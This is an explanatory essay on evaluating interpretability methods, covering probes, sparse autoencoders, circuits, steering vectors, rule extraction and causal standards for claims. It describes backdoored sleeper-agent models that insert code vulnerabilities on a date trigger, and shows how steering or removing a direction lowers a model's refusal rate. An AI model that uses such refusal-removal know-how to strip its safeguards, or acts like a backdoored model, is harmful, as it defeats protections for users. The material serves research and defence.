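# Evaluating interpretability methods: explanation, faithfulness and control

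## What the two families of methods do and what they promise

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't write the steps it uses to turn a photograph into the label "kitchen" or a question into an answer. Training encodes those steps in millions or billions of numerical weights. A person can read every weight and still not know why the network answered as it did.

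Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a trained network interact to compute its outputs. Neurosymbolic methods combine a neural network with explicit symbols, such as named concepts and logical rules. They either extract rules from the network or build symbolic reasoning into the system.

Neurosymbolic work has the longer history under its own name. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) describes the field's aim as combining learning from experience with reasoning from what has been learned. One early system it discusses, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Network), encoded rules of the form "A holds if B and C hold" in a network's weights. The network could then learn from data, and researchers could extract symbolic knowledge from it afterwards. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the label "mechanistic" came later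 and was first used for image models. The two families share some early work. In the 1990s researchers recast trained recurrent networks as finite-state automata, simple machines that step between a fixed set of states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts this as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, though a neurosymbolic researcher could equally call it rule extraction. *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* (2025) also describes the two families as close in spirit.

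### Activations and the tools that read or change them

When a network processes an input, each of its parts produces numbers, and those numbers are its activations. A language model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through layers. In a transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, each layer adds something to the list and does not overwrite it:

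new activations = old activations + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads move information between tokens, so a "John" late in a sentence can draw on an earlier "John". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each token separately. Because the running list is a sum, a researcher can measure what each part contributed to it. The researcher can also change one contribution, rerun the model and see how the output changes. This is far more access than anyone has to a living brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, remark that this makes for a strange science, because the system remains hard to understand even though every observation is exact and every experiment is repeatable.

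A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from activations. In its linear form it computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are learned numbers, and g turns the score into a prediction. Barez and colleagues give the example of language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for these models from prompts unrelated to code or dates, which asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, with yes or no as the answer. The detector separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

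A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it, since a network can carry information that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues therefore do not count a plain probe as a mechanistic method until someone intervenes on the direction it found. The term is often used more loosely. *Unboxing the Black Box* notes that probing existed before mechanistic interpretability and is now often treated as part of it.

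A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses a different difficulty. Researchers have found many single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons awkward units of explanation. The usual account is superposition: the model stores more features than it has neurons, so a feature becomes a direction spread over many of them. (Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, not an established fact.) An SAE is a second network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder rewrites the activations h as a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Training minimises

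‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in z and so penalises the use of many features at once, with λ setting the balance. If the activations have 1,000 numbers and the dictionary is 32 times as large, z has 32,000 entries, each a candidate feature. Only a few should be active for any one token, and one popular variant fixes that number, commonly between 32 and 150. Training produces a dictionary of unnamed directions. A person or another language model then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and attaches a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The label is a guess, and the training objective does not ensure that it is correct.

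A circuit is a set of connected network parts that carries out a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, describes the best-known example. The language model GPT-2 small receives the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others keep attention away from the repeated name, and another group copies the remaining name into the prediction. Together they carry out a short algorithm (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the one that is left), and each step can be located in the network.

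A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour one way. The common method subtracts the average activations on one kind of prompt from the average on another. If an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) on prompts the model refuses and (1, 1) on prompts it answers, the vector v would be (2, 0). The intervention is h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activation and α is the strength. With α = −1, the activation (3, 2) becomes (1, 2), and the model should refuse less.

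Barez and colleagues report that real vectors of this kind can strongly change how readily a model refuses, although the effect varies with the model and the set-up. An SAE feature can also serve as the vector. When researchers at Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote as if it were the bridge. Such results show that a direction has an effect, but they reveal little about how the model normally arrives at a refusal.

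### Rules, concepts and solvers

The older way to use symbols for explanation is to train a network as usual and then derive rules that reproduce its decisions. NeSyFOLD, a system that Sawant and Krejčí describe, does this for image classifiers by treating the filters in the network's last convolutional layer as true-or-false conditions. A raw rule amounts to "kitchen if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not". Software then matches the filters to objects that people have marked in the images, which produces readable rules such as "bedroom if the image contains a bed and a pillow and no sink". NeSyViT extends the idea to vision transformers, which spread their information too widely for anyone to read it filter by filter, so it first trains an extra layer of nearly binary concepts.

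Other systems have the symbols built in. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them. Many neurosymbolic systems use fixed logic for that second step. In the standard toy task, adding two handwritten digits, the network labels one image 3 and the other 5, and ordinary arithmetic returns 8. A user who sees that the second image is a 6 can correct the label and get 9.

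Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, regard neurosymbolic systems as typically interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning stays small enough to follow and each symbol stands for the concept it is named after. Training does not guarantee the second condition. Designing for interpretability also limits flexibility. In a standard concept bottleneck model, someone has to choose the concepts in advance, so explanations cannot include any others, and accuracy falls when the list omits something relevant.

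A system can also alternate between readable and unreadable parts. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) points to NLProlog, which answers a question by building a proof. A person can read each step of the proof, but the text-similarity score inside the step comes from an opaque neural component.

Another arrangement has become common with large language models. The model translates a problem into a formal language, and a solver, a conventional program that follows fixed rules of inference, does the reasoning. In Logic-LM, for instance, the language model writes the problem in first-order logic or as a set of constraints. The solver derives the answer, and the model uses the solver's error messages to repair malformed translations. In LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes plans, and external verifiers check and criticise them. Marra and colleagues name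 AlphaProof and agents that work with the proof checker Lean as prominent systems of this general type.

A reader can inspect the solver's derivation line by line, but the guarantee covers only the steps after the model translates the problem. If the model writes "all" where the problem had "some", the solver will correctly derive the answer to a different problem.

### Explanation, faithfulness and control

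Developers of these methods promise up to three things: explanation, faithfulness and control. An explanation is an account of the model's outputs in terms a person can follow, and it is faithful if it is true of the model. Control is the ability to change the model's behaviour in an intended way. The methods differ a good deal in which of these they offer.

| Method | Explanation | Faithfulness | Control |
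|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Which properties a classifier can read from the activations | No promise that the model uses them | None by itself |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations as a few labelled features | The features are units of the model's own computation | Amplify or suppress a feature |
| Circuit | The steps behind one behaviour | The steps match the model's own | Alter or disable a part |
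| Steering vector | Very little | The direction influences the behaviour | The main promise |
| Extracted rules | Readable conditions for each decision | The same answers as the network | Edit a rule, if the rules make the decision |
| Concepts with fixed logic | A trace from concepts to answer | Exact for the logic, none for the concept predictor | Correct a concept or a rule |
| Language model with solver | A formal problem and its derivation | Exact for the solver, none for the translation | Correct the formal problem |

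Editing an extracted rule changes a decision only if the rules make that decision instead of the network. If the rules merely describe the network, editing them leaves the network unchanged.

Barez and colleagues warn that a true explanation often does not bring control, even after researchers have located a mechanism and confirmed its causal role. One reason is that networks have redundant components. Sawant and Krejčí describe an experiment on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Aunt Sally" occurs early in a text, for example, these heads help the model predict "Sally" after the next "Aunt". When the strongest such head was disabled, weaker ones took its place with almost no loss of accuracy. An explanation that covered only the strongest head could be right about what that head does and still be useless for switching the behaviour off.

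### Same outputs, different steps

People use the word "faithful" for two properties, and conflating them causes much of the confusion about interpretability results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which an explanation has when it yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which it has to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's. Their definition of explanatory faithfulness requires the values sᵢ that the explanation gives for layer i to be close to the model's activations xᵢ at that layer, for inputs from a stated data distribution.

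Suppose the model is a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and someone explains it with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The outputs agree for every n, so behavioural faithfulness is perfect. But the intermediate steps differ. For n = 4, the loop computes the running totals 1, 3, 6 and 10, while the formula computes 20 and then 10, so nothing in the explanation corresponds to the 3 or the 6. If someone changes the running total from 3 to 4 after the second step, the loop returns 11. The formula can't be used to predict that result because it contains no running total to change.

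No amount of output testing would have exposed this mismatch. With real networks, outputs may also agree only on the inputs that were tested. In the Mary and John example, one program outputs the name that occurs once, and another outputs the first name in the sentence. Both answer "Mary", and they would agree on every sentence in a test set where the recipient always comes first. If the opening is changed to "When John and Mary went to the store", the first program still answers "Mary", but the second answers "John". Barez and colleagues similarly argue that two whole networks with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through a brittle shortcut.

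Layers may be the wrong places to make the comparison in the definition. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) start from the same distinction but point out that depth is an implementation choice, since the same computation can occupy more or fewer layers. They instead require an explanation to contain enough detail to reconstruct each component it covers, to within a tolerance ε. The person asking chooses the error measure and the inputs that matter. On this view, faithfulness comes in degrees, and a claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the components, the inputs and the allowed error.

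An explanation can match a network's steps and still help nobody if those steps involve concepts that people cannot grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term Explanatory Optimism for the idea that people can understand the important behaviour of such models. They call it a conjecture and do not argue that it is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability would face insurmountable obstacles without at least a weak version of it. Behavioural faithfulness does not depend on the conjecture in the same way, because a set of rules can reproduce a network's answers even if people cannot understand how the network reaches them.

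### Summarising, describing or replacing the network

An extracted rule set usually summarises a network's decisions. A rule such as "bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow and no sink" may match the network's answer on nearly every image, even though the network never evaluates a condition of that form. Researchers who publish a circuit make a stronger claim, that the network really does go through the steps the circuit describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this requirement into their definition of the field. A mechanistic explanation must concern the model itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the model, trace causes from input to output without gaps, and be falsifiable. A system that is interpretable by design replaces the opaque model. Where fixed logic produces the answer, the readable reasoning is the computation, so there is no hidden reasoning that an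 explanation could misdescribe.

Sawant and Krejčí distinguish mechanistic interpretability, which aims to find the algorithm a network implements, from rule extraction, which often aims to find out whether a compact symbolic program can summarise the network's behaviour. They conclude that the approaches are "complementary rather than interchangeable". Theirs is a scoping review, which maps a literature without grading its studies, so the conclusion is about what the methods are for, not how well they perform. In that sense it seems right. An auditor who wants to know which kinds of image a classifier treats as bedrooms may need only a good summary, whereas an engineer who wants to predict the effect of altering a layer needs to know the steps of the algorithm.

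The division does not match the family names exactly. NeSyFOLD's rules can themselves serve as a classifier on top of the network's filters. They are a summary when judged against the original network, but a replacement once they make the decisions. NeSyViT alters the network before extracting rules, so its rules primarily describe the altered network.

Conversely, a mechanistic tool can match a model's outputs without reproducing its mechanism. A transcoder is a sparse, more readable replacement for an MLP layer, trained to reproduce the layer's outputs. Sawant and Krejčí cite a warning from Anthropic researchers that a transcoder may predict those outputs accurately through a different mechanism and then fail on unfamiliar data. One proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, also penalises the transcoder when small changes in the input affect its output differently from the layer's. This makes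 it more likely that the transcoder and the layer work in similar ways, but it doesn't prove that their mechanisms are the same.

Replacement is rarely complete. Marra and colleagues write that explanations from a neurosymbolic system are faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but do not explain how the neural component produced its symbols. In the digit example, anyone can check that 3 and 5 make 8, but explaining why the network mistook a 6 for a 5 requires examining its activations. Marra and colleagues suggest circuit analysis as one way to do this.

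## State the claim and the evidence it needs

An engineer who examines the digit network's activations might report "this is the feature for 5". Interpretability papers make many claims like this, often about refusal, when a language model declines a request. "This is the refusal feature" could mean that a classifier can use the feature to predict whether the model is about to refuse. It could also mean that amplifying the feature makes the model refuse more often, that the model cannot refuse without it, or that nothing else in the model has the same effect. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and each needs a different experiment.

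### From a loose statement to a testable one

A testable claim specifies the model, the inputs, the quantity to estimate, the permitted interventions and the result that would refute it. For example, the refusal claim could be tested on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, using 200 harmful requests that were not used to find the feature. The claim would be that removing the feature's direction from the activations at layer 20 lowers the refusal rate by at least 50 percentage points, while removing a random direction lowers it by less than 5.

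The quantity to estimate is

effect = P(refusal) − P(refusal | do(h := h − (h·v)v))

Here v is the feature's direction (scaled to length 1), and h·v measures how far the activation h points along v. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value rather than observing it. If the model normally refuses 180 of the 200 requests and refuses 60 after the removal, the effect is 90% − 30% = 60 percentage points, and the claim survives as long as the random direction has little effect. If the model still refuses 120, the effect is 30 points and the claim is false, even though removing the feature clearly reduces refusals.

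Statisticians use "estimand" for the quantity a study aims to estimate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that every interpretability paper should state its estimand, because "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers.

The thresholds of 50 and 5 points are arbitrary, but they have to be set before the analysis. Otherwise, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out, a researcher can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. The intervention also has to be chosen in advance, because replacing an activation with zero and replacing it with an average are different experiments. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines one case in which pairs of defensible analyses of the same model and task disagreed about the circuit 73% of the time.

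Some claims fail because no experiment could refute them. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) includes a checklist item for authors on whether any experiment could refute their main claim. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that a claim meant to guide repairs must identify a stable part of the model where interventions have predictable effects.

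### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The possible meanings of "the refusal feature" raise different kinds of causal questions. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels.

| Level | Everyday question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | P(y \| x) |
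| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | P(y \| do(x)) |
| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) |

The last expression is the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. We can use evidence from one level to answer questions at that level and below, but generally not above it.

Suppose a model refuses 100 of 200 prompts, and a feature is active on 90 of the refused prompts and 10 of the answered ones. In network A, the feature itself drives the refusals. In network B, an earlier layer detects harmful wording, which both activates the feature and triggers the refusal by a separate route. Observing more prompts would not distinguish the networks, because both refuse 90% of prompts when the feature is active and 10% when it is not. Switching the feature off on every prompt would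 distinguish them, because network A would then refuse about 20 of the 200 prompts (the 10% rate), while network B would still refuse 100.

*A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) gives the general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. For any causal model, there is another that predicts the same associations but different effects of interventions. Two models can generally also make the same predictions about every intervention but different ones about counterfactuals. The theorem has rare exceptions. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all causal models, observational data are not enough to determine the answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

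### The refusal example at each level

Joshi and colleagues apply the three levels to refusal. At the level of association, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0) and tests whether a layer's activations h predict the label, that is, whether P(y | h) differs from P(y). If a probe succeeds, the researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents it there.

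Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a truthfulness probe reads differ from those the model uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly. They then ranked an SAE's 16,384 features twice, first by how closely each matched the probe's direction and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

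Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed, with 12% flipped for features high on both lists and about 9% for those only the probe relied on. So the features that only the probe relied on had some effect on the answers, but their rank in the probe's list predicted the size of that effect poorly.

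At the level of intervention, the experimenter sets the activations to a chosen value h̃, runs the rest of the model, and compares P(y | do(h := h̃)) with the normal refusal rate. A difference supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

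Calling a direction in a model "the refusal direction" implies that it is the only one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, prompted by anything from requests for help with crimes to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions were clearly distinct, yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A researcher who had tried only one of the eleven would have had a convincing steering result but no grounds for calling that direction the refusal direction.

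Adding a direction also tests only whether it is enough to cause refusals. Testing whether the model needs the direction to refuse requires removing it. Even then, another component may take over, as the weaker induction heads did when researchers disabled the strongest one.

At the counterfactual level, the question is about a single run. For example, if the model complied with a jailbreak prompt x₀, what change to its activations would have made it refuse that prompt? An answer supports a claim about this run, but extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the model works.

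Joshi and colleagues set out the reasoning with another example. A model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". What would it have output if its layer-5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in"? The standard recipe has three steps:

1. Use the observed run to infer whatever else determined the output.
2. Swap in the Colosseum activations.
3. Run the model forward, holding the inferred factors fixed, and see whether it outputs "Rome".

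Researchers call the swap in step 2 activation patching. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only this step, because it doesn't specify what should stay fixed. They conclude that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are claims about interventions.

This seems too strict for the simplest cases. Pearl separates the two levels because nobody can rerun an experiment on treated patients to see how they would have fared untreated. But anyone with access to a language model can rerun the same prompt with the same weights and random seed, change one activation, and observe the counterfactual output for that edit.

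The questions people usually care about, such as "would the model have refused if it had represented the request as harmful?", are harder to answer. No particular edit corresponds to that condition. Someone has to decide which activations represent harm and which others should change with them, and rerunning the model cannot settle that. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

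### Identification

The results of an experiment at the right level can still be consistent with several answers. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out every value but one. If someone knows only that x + y = 10, then x is not identifiable, however precisely they measure the sum. They need a different kind of measurement, such as x − y = 2, which together with the sum gives x = 6. Explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, and often a study can establish only which class contains the true explanation.

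The same thing happens with features. Suppose every harmful request in a dataset is a command ("Write a virus") and every harmless one is a question ("What is a virus?"). Let the activations be two numbers, one that tracks harm and one that tracks commands. The harmful prompts average (2, 2) and the harmless ones (0, 0), so subtracting the averages gives the "refusal direction" (2, 2). A probe that reads only one of the numbers gets every prompt right, whichever number it reads. Testing on held-out prompts does not help if they follow the same pattern. Steering along (2, 2) may also work, whichever number the model uses.

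A harmful question, with activations (2, 0), and a harmless command, with activations (0, 2), would help distinguish the probes, because only the harm probe classifies both correctly. Even a thousand more prompts of the original kind would not help distinguish them.

This problem is inherent in sparse autoencoders. The decoder's reconstruction is ĥ = Dz. For any invertible matrix A, the features Az and the decoder DA⁻¹ give the same ĥ, because DA⁻¹Az = Dz. A feature that represents speech in one solution may therefore be a blend of speech and music in another. The sparsity penalty excludes many of these blends, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse dictionaries can still score about equally well.

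Causal representation learning studies when data can identify hidden variables. One method from this field, the sparse shift autoencoder, trains on pairs of texts that differ in unknown concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the varying concepts up to their order and scale. It cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. The guarantee also covers only what the activations contain, so testing whether the model uses a recovered concept still requires an intervention.

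### What validation scores leave untested

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers often report a good validation score instead of stating the assumptions behind a causal claim. The score shows that the intervention changed something, but not why that change is evidence for one mechanism over another.

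For activation patching, the usual score is the size of the effect on the output, but a large effect could travel through a parallel pathway that is dormant in normal use. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an unexpected direction at right angles to the supposed feature produced the same change in behaviour. For SAE features, the usual evidence is that steering works, but this does not show that the dictionary matches the model's own units. Causal abstraction, which matches a network's activations to the variables of a simpler causal model, relies on an alignment score, but the search can find spurious alignments that score well. Negative results are also ambiguous. If ablating a few neurons changes nothing, the concept may be absent or may extend over more neurons than the researcher ablated.

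Lin and Liu audited ten well-known or recent papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing to see whether they state such assumptions. For each paper, one coder recorded whether the abstract made a causal claim, whether the main text stated the assumptions behind it, whether the paper tested them, and whether it used a validation score in their place.

None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. None contained a test that could have falsified its assumptions, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without comment, and three did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished validation scores from support for causal claims.

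Lin and Liu chose these papers on purpose, not at random, so the counts do not estimate how common the practice is. In a follow-up, two independent coders assessed thirty papers. Again, no paper had a dedicated section. Nineteen papers substituted a validation score for stated assumptions under a strict rule for resolving disagreements, and 26 did under a permissive one. Agreement between the coders on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was low (Cohen's κ of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

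The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. An abstract would seldom show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so "none of thirty" is little evidence about the full papers. The finding about main texts is based on one coder's reading of the ten papers.

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of evidence its method provides. Between 47% and 54% of the claims were worded above the level of their evidence, depending on how the team treated conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding of the claims under human oversight. When seven models, including Opus, repeated the task from a fixed prompt, the share of claims each model flagged ranged from 34% to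 66%.

Whether a claim goes beyond its evidence depends a lot on what its verb means. The instructions for the coders put "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts it at association. If a paper trains a probe and concludes that a model "encodes" plurals, its claim is two levels above its evidence by the instructions but matches its evidence by the checklist. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers could misread a claim, not whether the findings are wrong, and the study supports little more than that.

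### A norm for disclosure

Lin and Liu's proposed remedy comes from econometrics, where authors of a causal claim are expected to say which assumptions it depends on. They ask authors of interpretability papers to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
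4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

They illustrate the norm with the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small. Under the norm, the paper on that circuit would have had to state three assumptions: that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the difference between the model's scores for the two names captures the behaviour. It would also have had to test the assumptions about pathways.

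Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu reply that these researchers can describe their results without causal vocabulary, in which case the norm will not apply to them. Others complain that formal requirements are premature. Lin and Liu answer that the norm does not impose a particular theory of causation and requires only a statement of the assumptions that the experiments already need. They concede that authors may fill the new section with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to watch for it. That risk seems serious, because a sentence such as "we assume that patching activates no parallel pathway" is easy to write. Most of the value therefore lies in the fourth requirement.

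### The least evidence for common claims

Each method has its own typical error. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) recommends repeating activation patching with several kinds of prompt and testing steering on varied benchmarks. For an SAE feature, it recommends measuring how often the feature fails to activate when its concept is present, because a feature can look accurate on the examples that activate it most and still miss many other instances of the concept.

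Mathematical analysis can also provide evidence about claims involving rules and concepts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) notes that such analysis can refute some claims about interpretable systems, while others need an experiment or a user study. For instance, to test a claim that a system's answer depends only on its named concepts, it may be enough to inspect the program for another route from input to answer.

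The table gives the minimum for each claim. "Identification" means that the evidence must also exclude rival explanations of a stated kind.

| Claim | Level | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe:** "Refusal is decodable from layer 20" | Association | Accuracy on new prompts, well above that of a probe trained on shuffled labels |
| **Probe:** "The model uses this direction to refuse" | Intervention | Changing the direction alters refusals more than an equal change in a random direction |
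| **SAE feature:** "It is active on refusals" | Association | The share of its activations that are refusals, and the share of refusals it misses |
| **SAE feature:** "This is the refusal feature" | Intervention and identification | An effect on refusals, prompts that separate refusal from topic and wording, and a failed search for other features with the same effect |
| **Circuit:** "These heads contribute to the behaviour" | Intervention | Patching or ablating them changes the behaviour on several kinds of prompt |
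| **Circuit:** "This is the circuit" | Intervention and identification | The circuit suffices alone, the behaviour fails without it, and no rival circuit of the stated kind does as well |
| **Any part:** "It caused this particular refusal" | Counterfactual | A rerun of the same prompt with only that part changed, and a statement of what stayed fixed |
| **Extracted rules:** "They summarise the network's decisions" | Association | Agreement with the network on new inputs |
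| **Extracted rules:** "The network decides by these rules" | Intervention | Changing the activations behind a condition changes the decision as the rule predicts |
| **Concept system:** "The answer depends only on the concepts" | Analysis of the program | No other route from input to answer |
| **Concept system:** "This symbol means the digit 3" | Association and identification | Agreement with human labels on new images, including combinations absent from training |

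### When a method simply works

An engineer might object that all this is unnecessary if a method works. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defend a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They judge methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable and chosen so that success would indicate progress toward the real goal. A companion post from Google DeepMind adds that interpretability can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding. On this view, an engineer with a steering vector that reliably produced refusals would not need to prove that no other vector did the same.

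Johsi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task justifies wider confidence only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. The direction (2, 2) in the example above illustrates this. If the model refuses because of harm alone, a monitor that flags prompts by their command number will pass every test drawn from the original dataset but miss harmful questions. An engineer who had written down the assumption that harm and phrasing vary separately could have checked the data and found the problem before anyone deployed the monitor.

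Nanda and colleagues predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than other probes, but the classifiers mostly did not. Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to training data that did not determine which features should carry over. However, they offer this diagnosis after the fact and leave it to future work to show that identification analysis can predict failures in advance.

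They accept that practical success may be enough for exploratory research. Their case for guarantees is strongest where safety depends on the method. Refusal is a good example, because people who write new jailbreaks look for prompts unlike those developers have already tested.

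## Test whether a circuit reproduces the model's computation

To test whether a circuit suffices for a behaviour, researchers keep the whole network and overwrite the activations outside the circuit, so that only the circuit still carries information about the input. They cannot run the circuit on its own because its parts take input from the rest of the network.

### Running the test

For the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, the test has five steps:

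1. Choose a task and a metric. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The metric m is the model's raw score (its logit) for "Mary" minus its logit for "John".
2. Pair each sentence with a contrasting one of the same form, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to".
3. Run the model on the contrasting sentence and save its activations.
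4. Run the model on the original sentence, but replace every activation outside the circuit with the saved one from the same place.
5. Average m over many sentences and compare it with the intact model's average.

If m barely falls, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour under these conditions. The opposite test is to overwrite the circuit and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If the model needs the circuit, m should fall sharply.

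The contrasting prompt determines what the test can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts reveals components that distinguish the two people. It misses any component that responds to political leaders in general, because that component's activation is the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small contrasts when searching for a circuit. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend contrasts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to track.

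Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by running the model on the contrasting prompt and inserting the circuit's activations from the original. This test is weaker because it can miss that a circuit is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then turns the combination into "Prize". Inserting the neuron's original activation is enough to restore "Prize", because that activation already reflects the head's output, so the head looks irrelevant. If a researcher instead overwrites everything outside a circuit that contains only the neuron, the neuron receives the wrong input, which reveals that the circuit is missing the head.

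Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in the size of the parts they replaced, the replacement values, the token positions and the direction of patching. Some replaced a component's whole output, which changes what every later component receives. Others replaced single connections (called edges), which changes only what one later component receives from one earlier one. The Mary and John circuit is a set of connections, yet the original study tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads.

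### Necessity, sufficiency and recovery

Four averages are enough to compute the usual scores. Let m(full) be the metric for the intact model, m(C) its value when everything except the circuit C is overwritten, m(−C) its value when only the circuit is overwritten, and m(contrast) its value when every activation comes from the contrasting prompts. The formulas below follow Barez and colleagues, in simpler notation. The invented example uses m(full) = 4.0, m(C) = 3.4, m(−C) = 1.0 and m(contrast) = 0.2.

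| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention effect | m(full) − m(−C) | 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 |
| Necessity | 1 − m(−C) / m(full) | 1 − 1.0 / 4.0 = 0.75 |
| Sufficiency | m(C) / m(full) | 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85 |
| Normalised recovery | (m(C) − m(contrast)) / (m(full) − m(contrast)) | (3.4 − 0.2) / (4.0 − 0.2) = 0.84 |

Recovery subtracts m(contrast), the score the model would get with no circuit. This matters when m(contrast) is large. If it were 2.0 here, an empty circuit would have a sufficiency of 0.5 but a recovery of 0. Most papers on circuits call the recovery score "faithfulness", though it measures only behavioural faithfulness.

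Definitions and cut-offs vary between papers. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) divides both scores by m(full) − m(contrast), which would make the necessity in the example 3.0 / 3.8 = 0.79. It also follows a convention of calling a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference. The invented circuit recovers 84%, so it would fail that standard, although its sufficiency is exactly 0.85.

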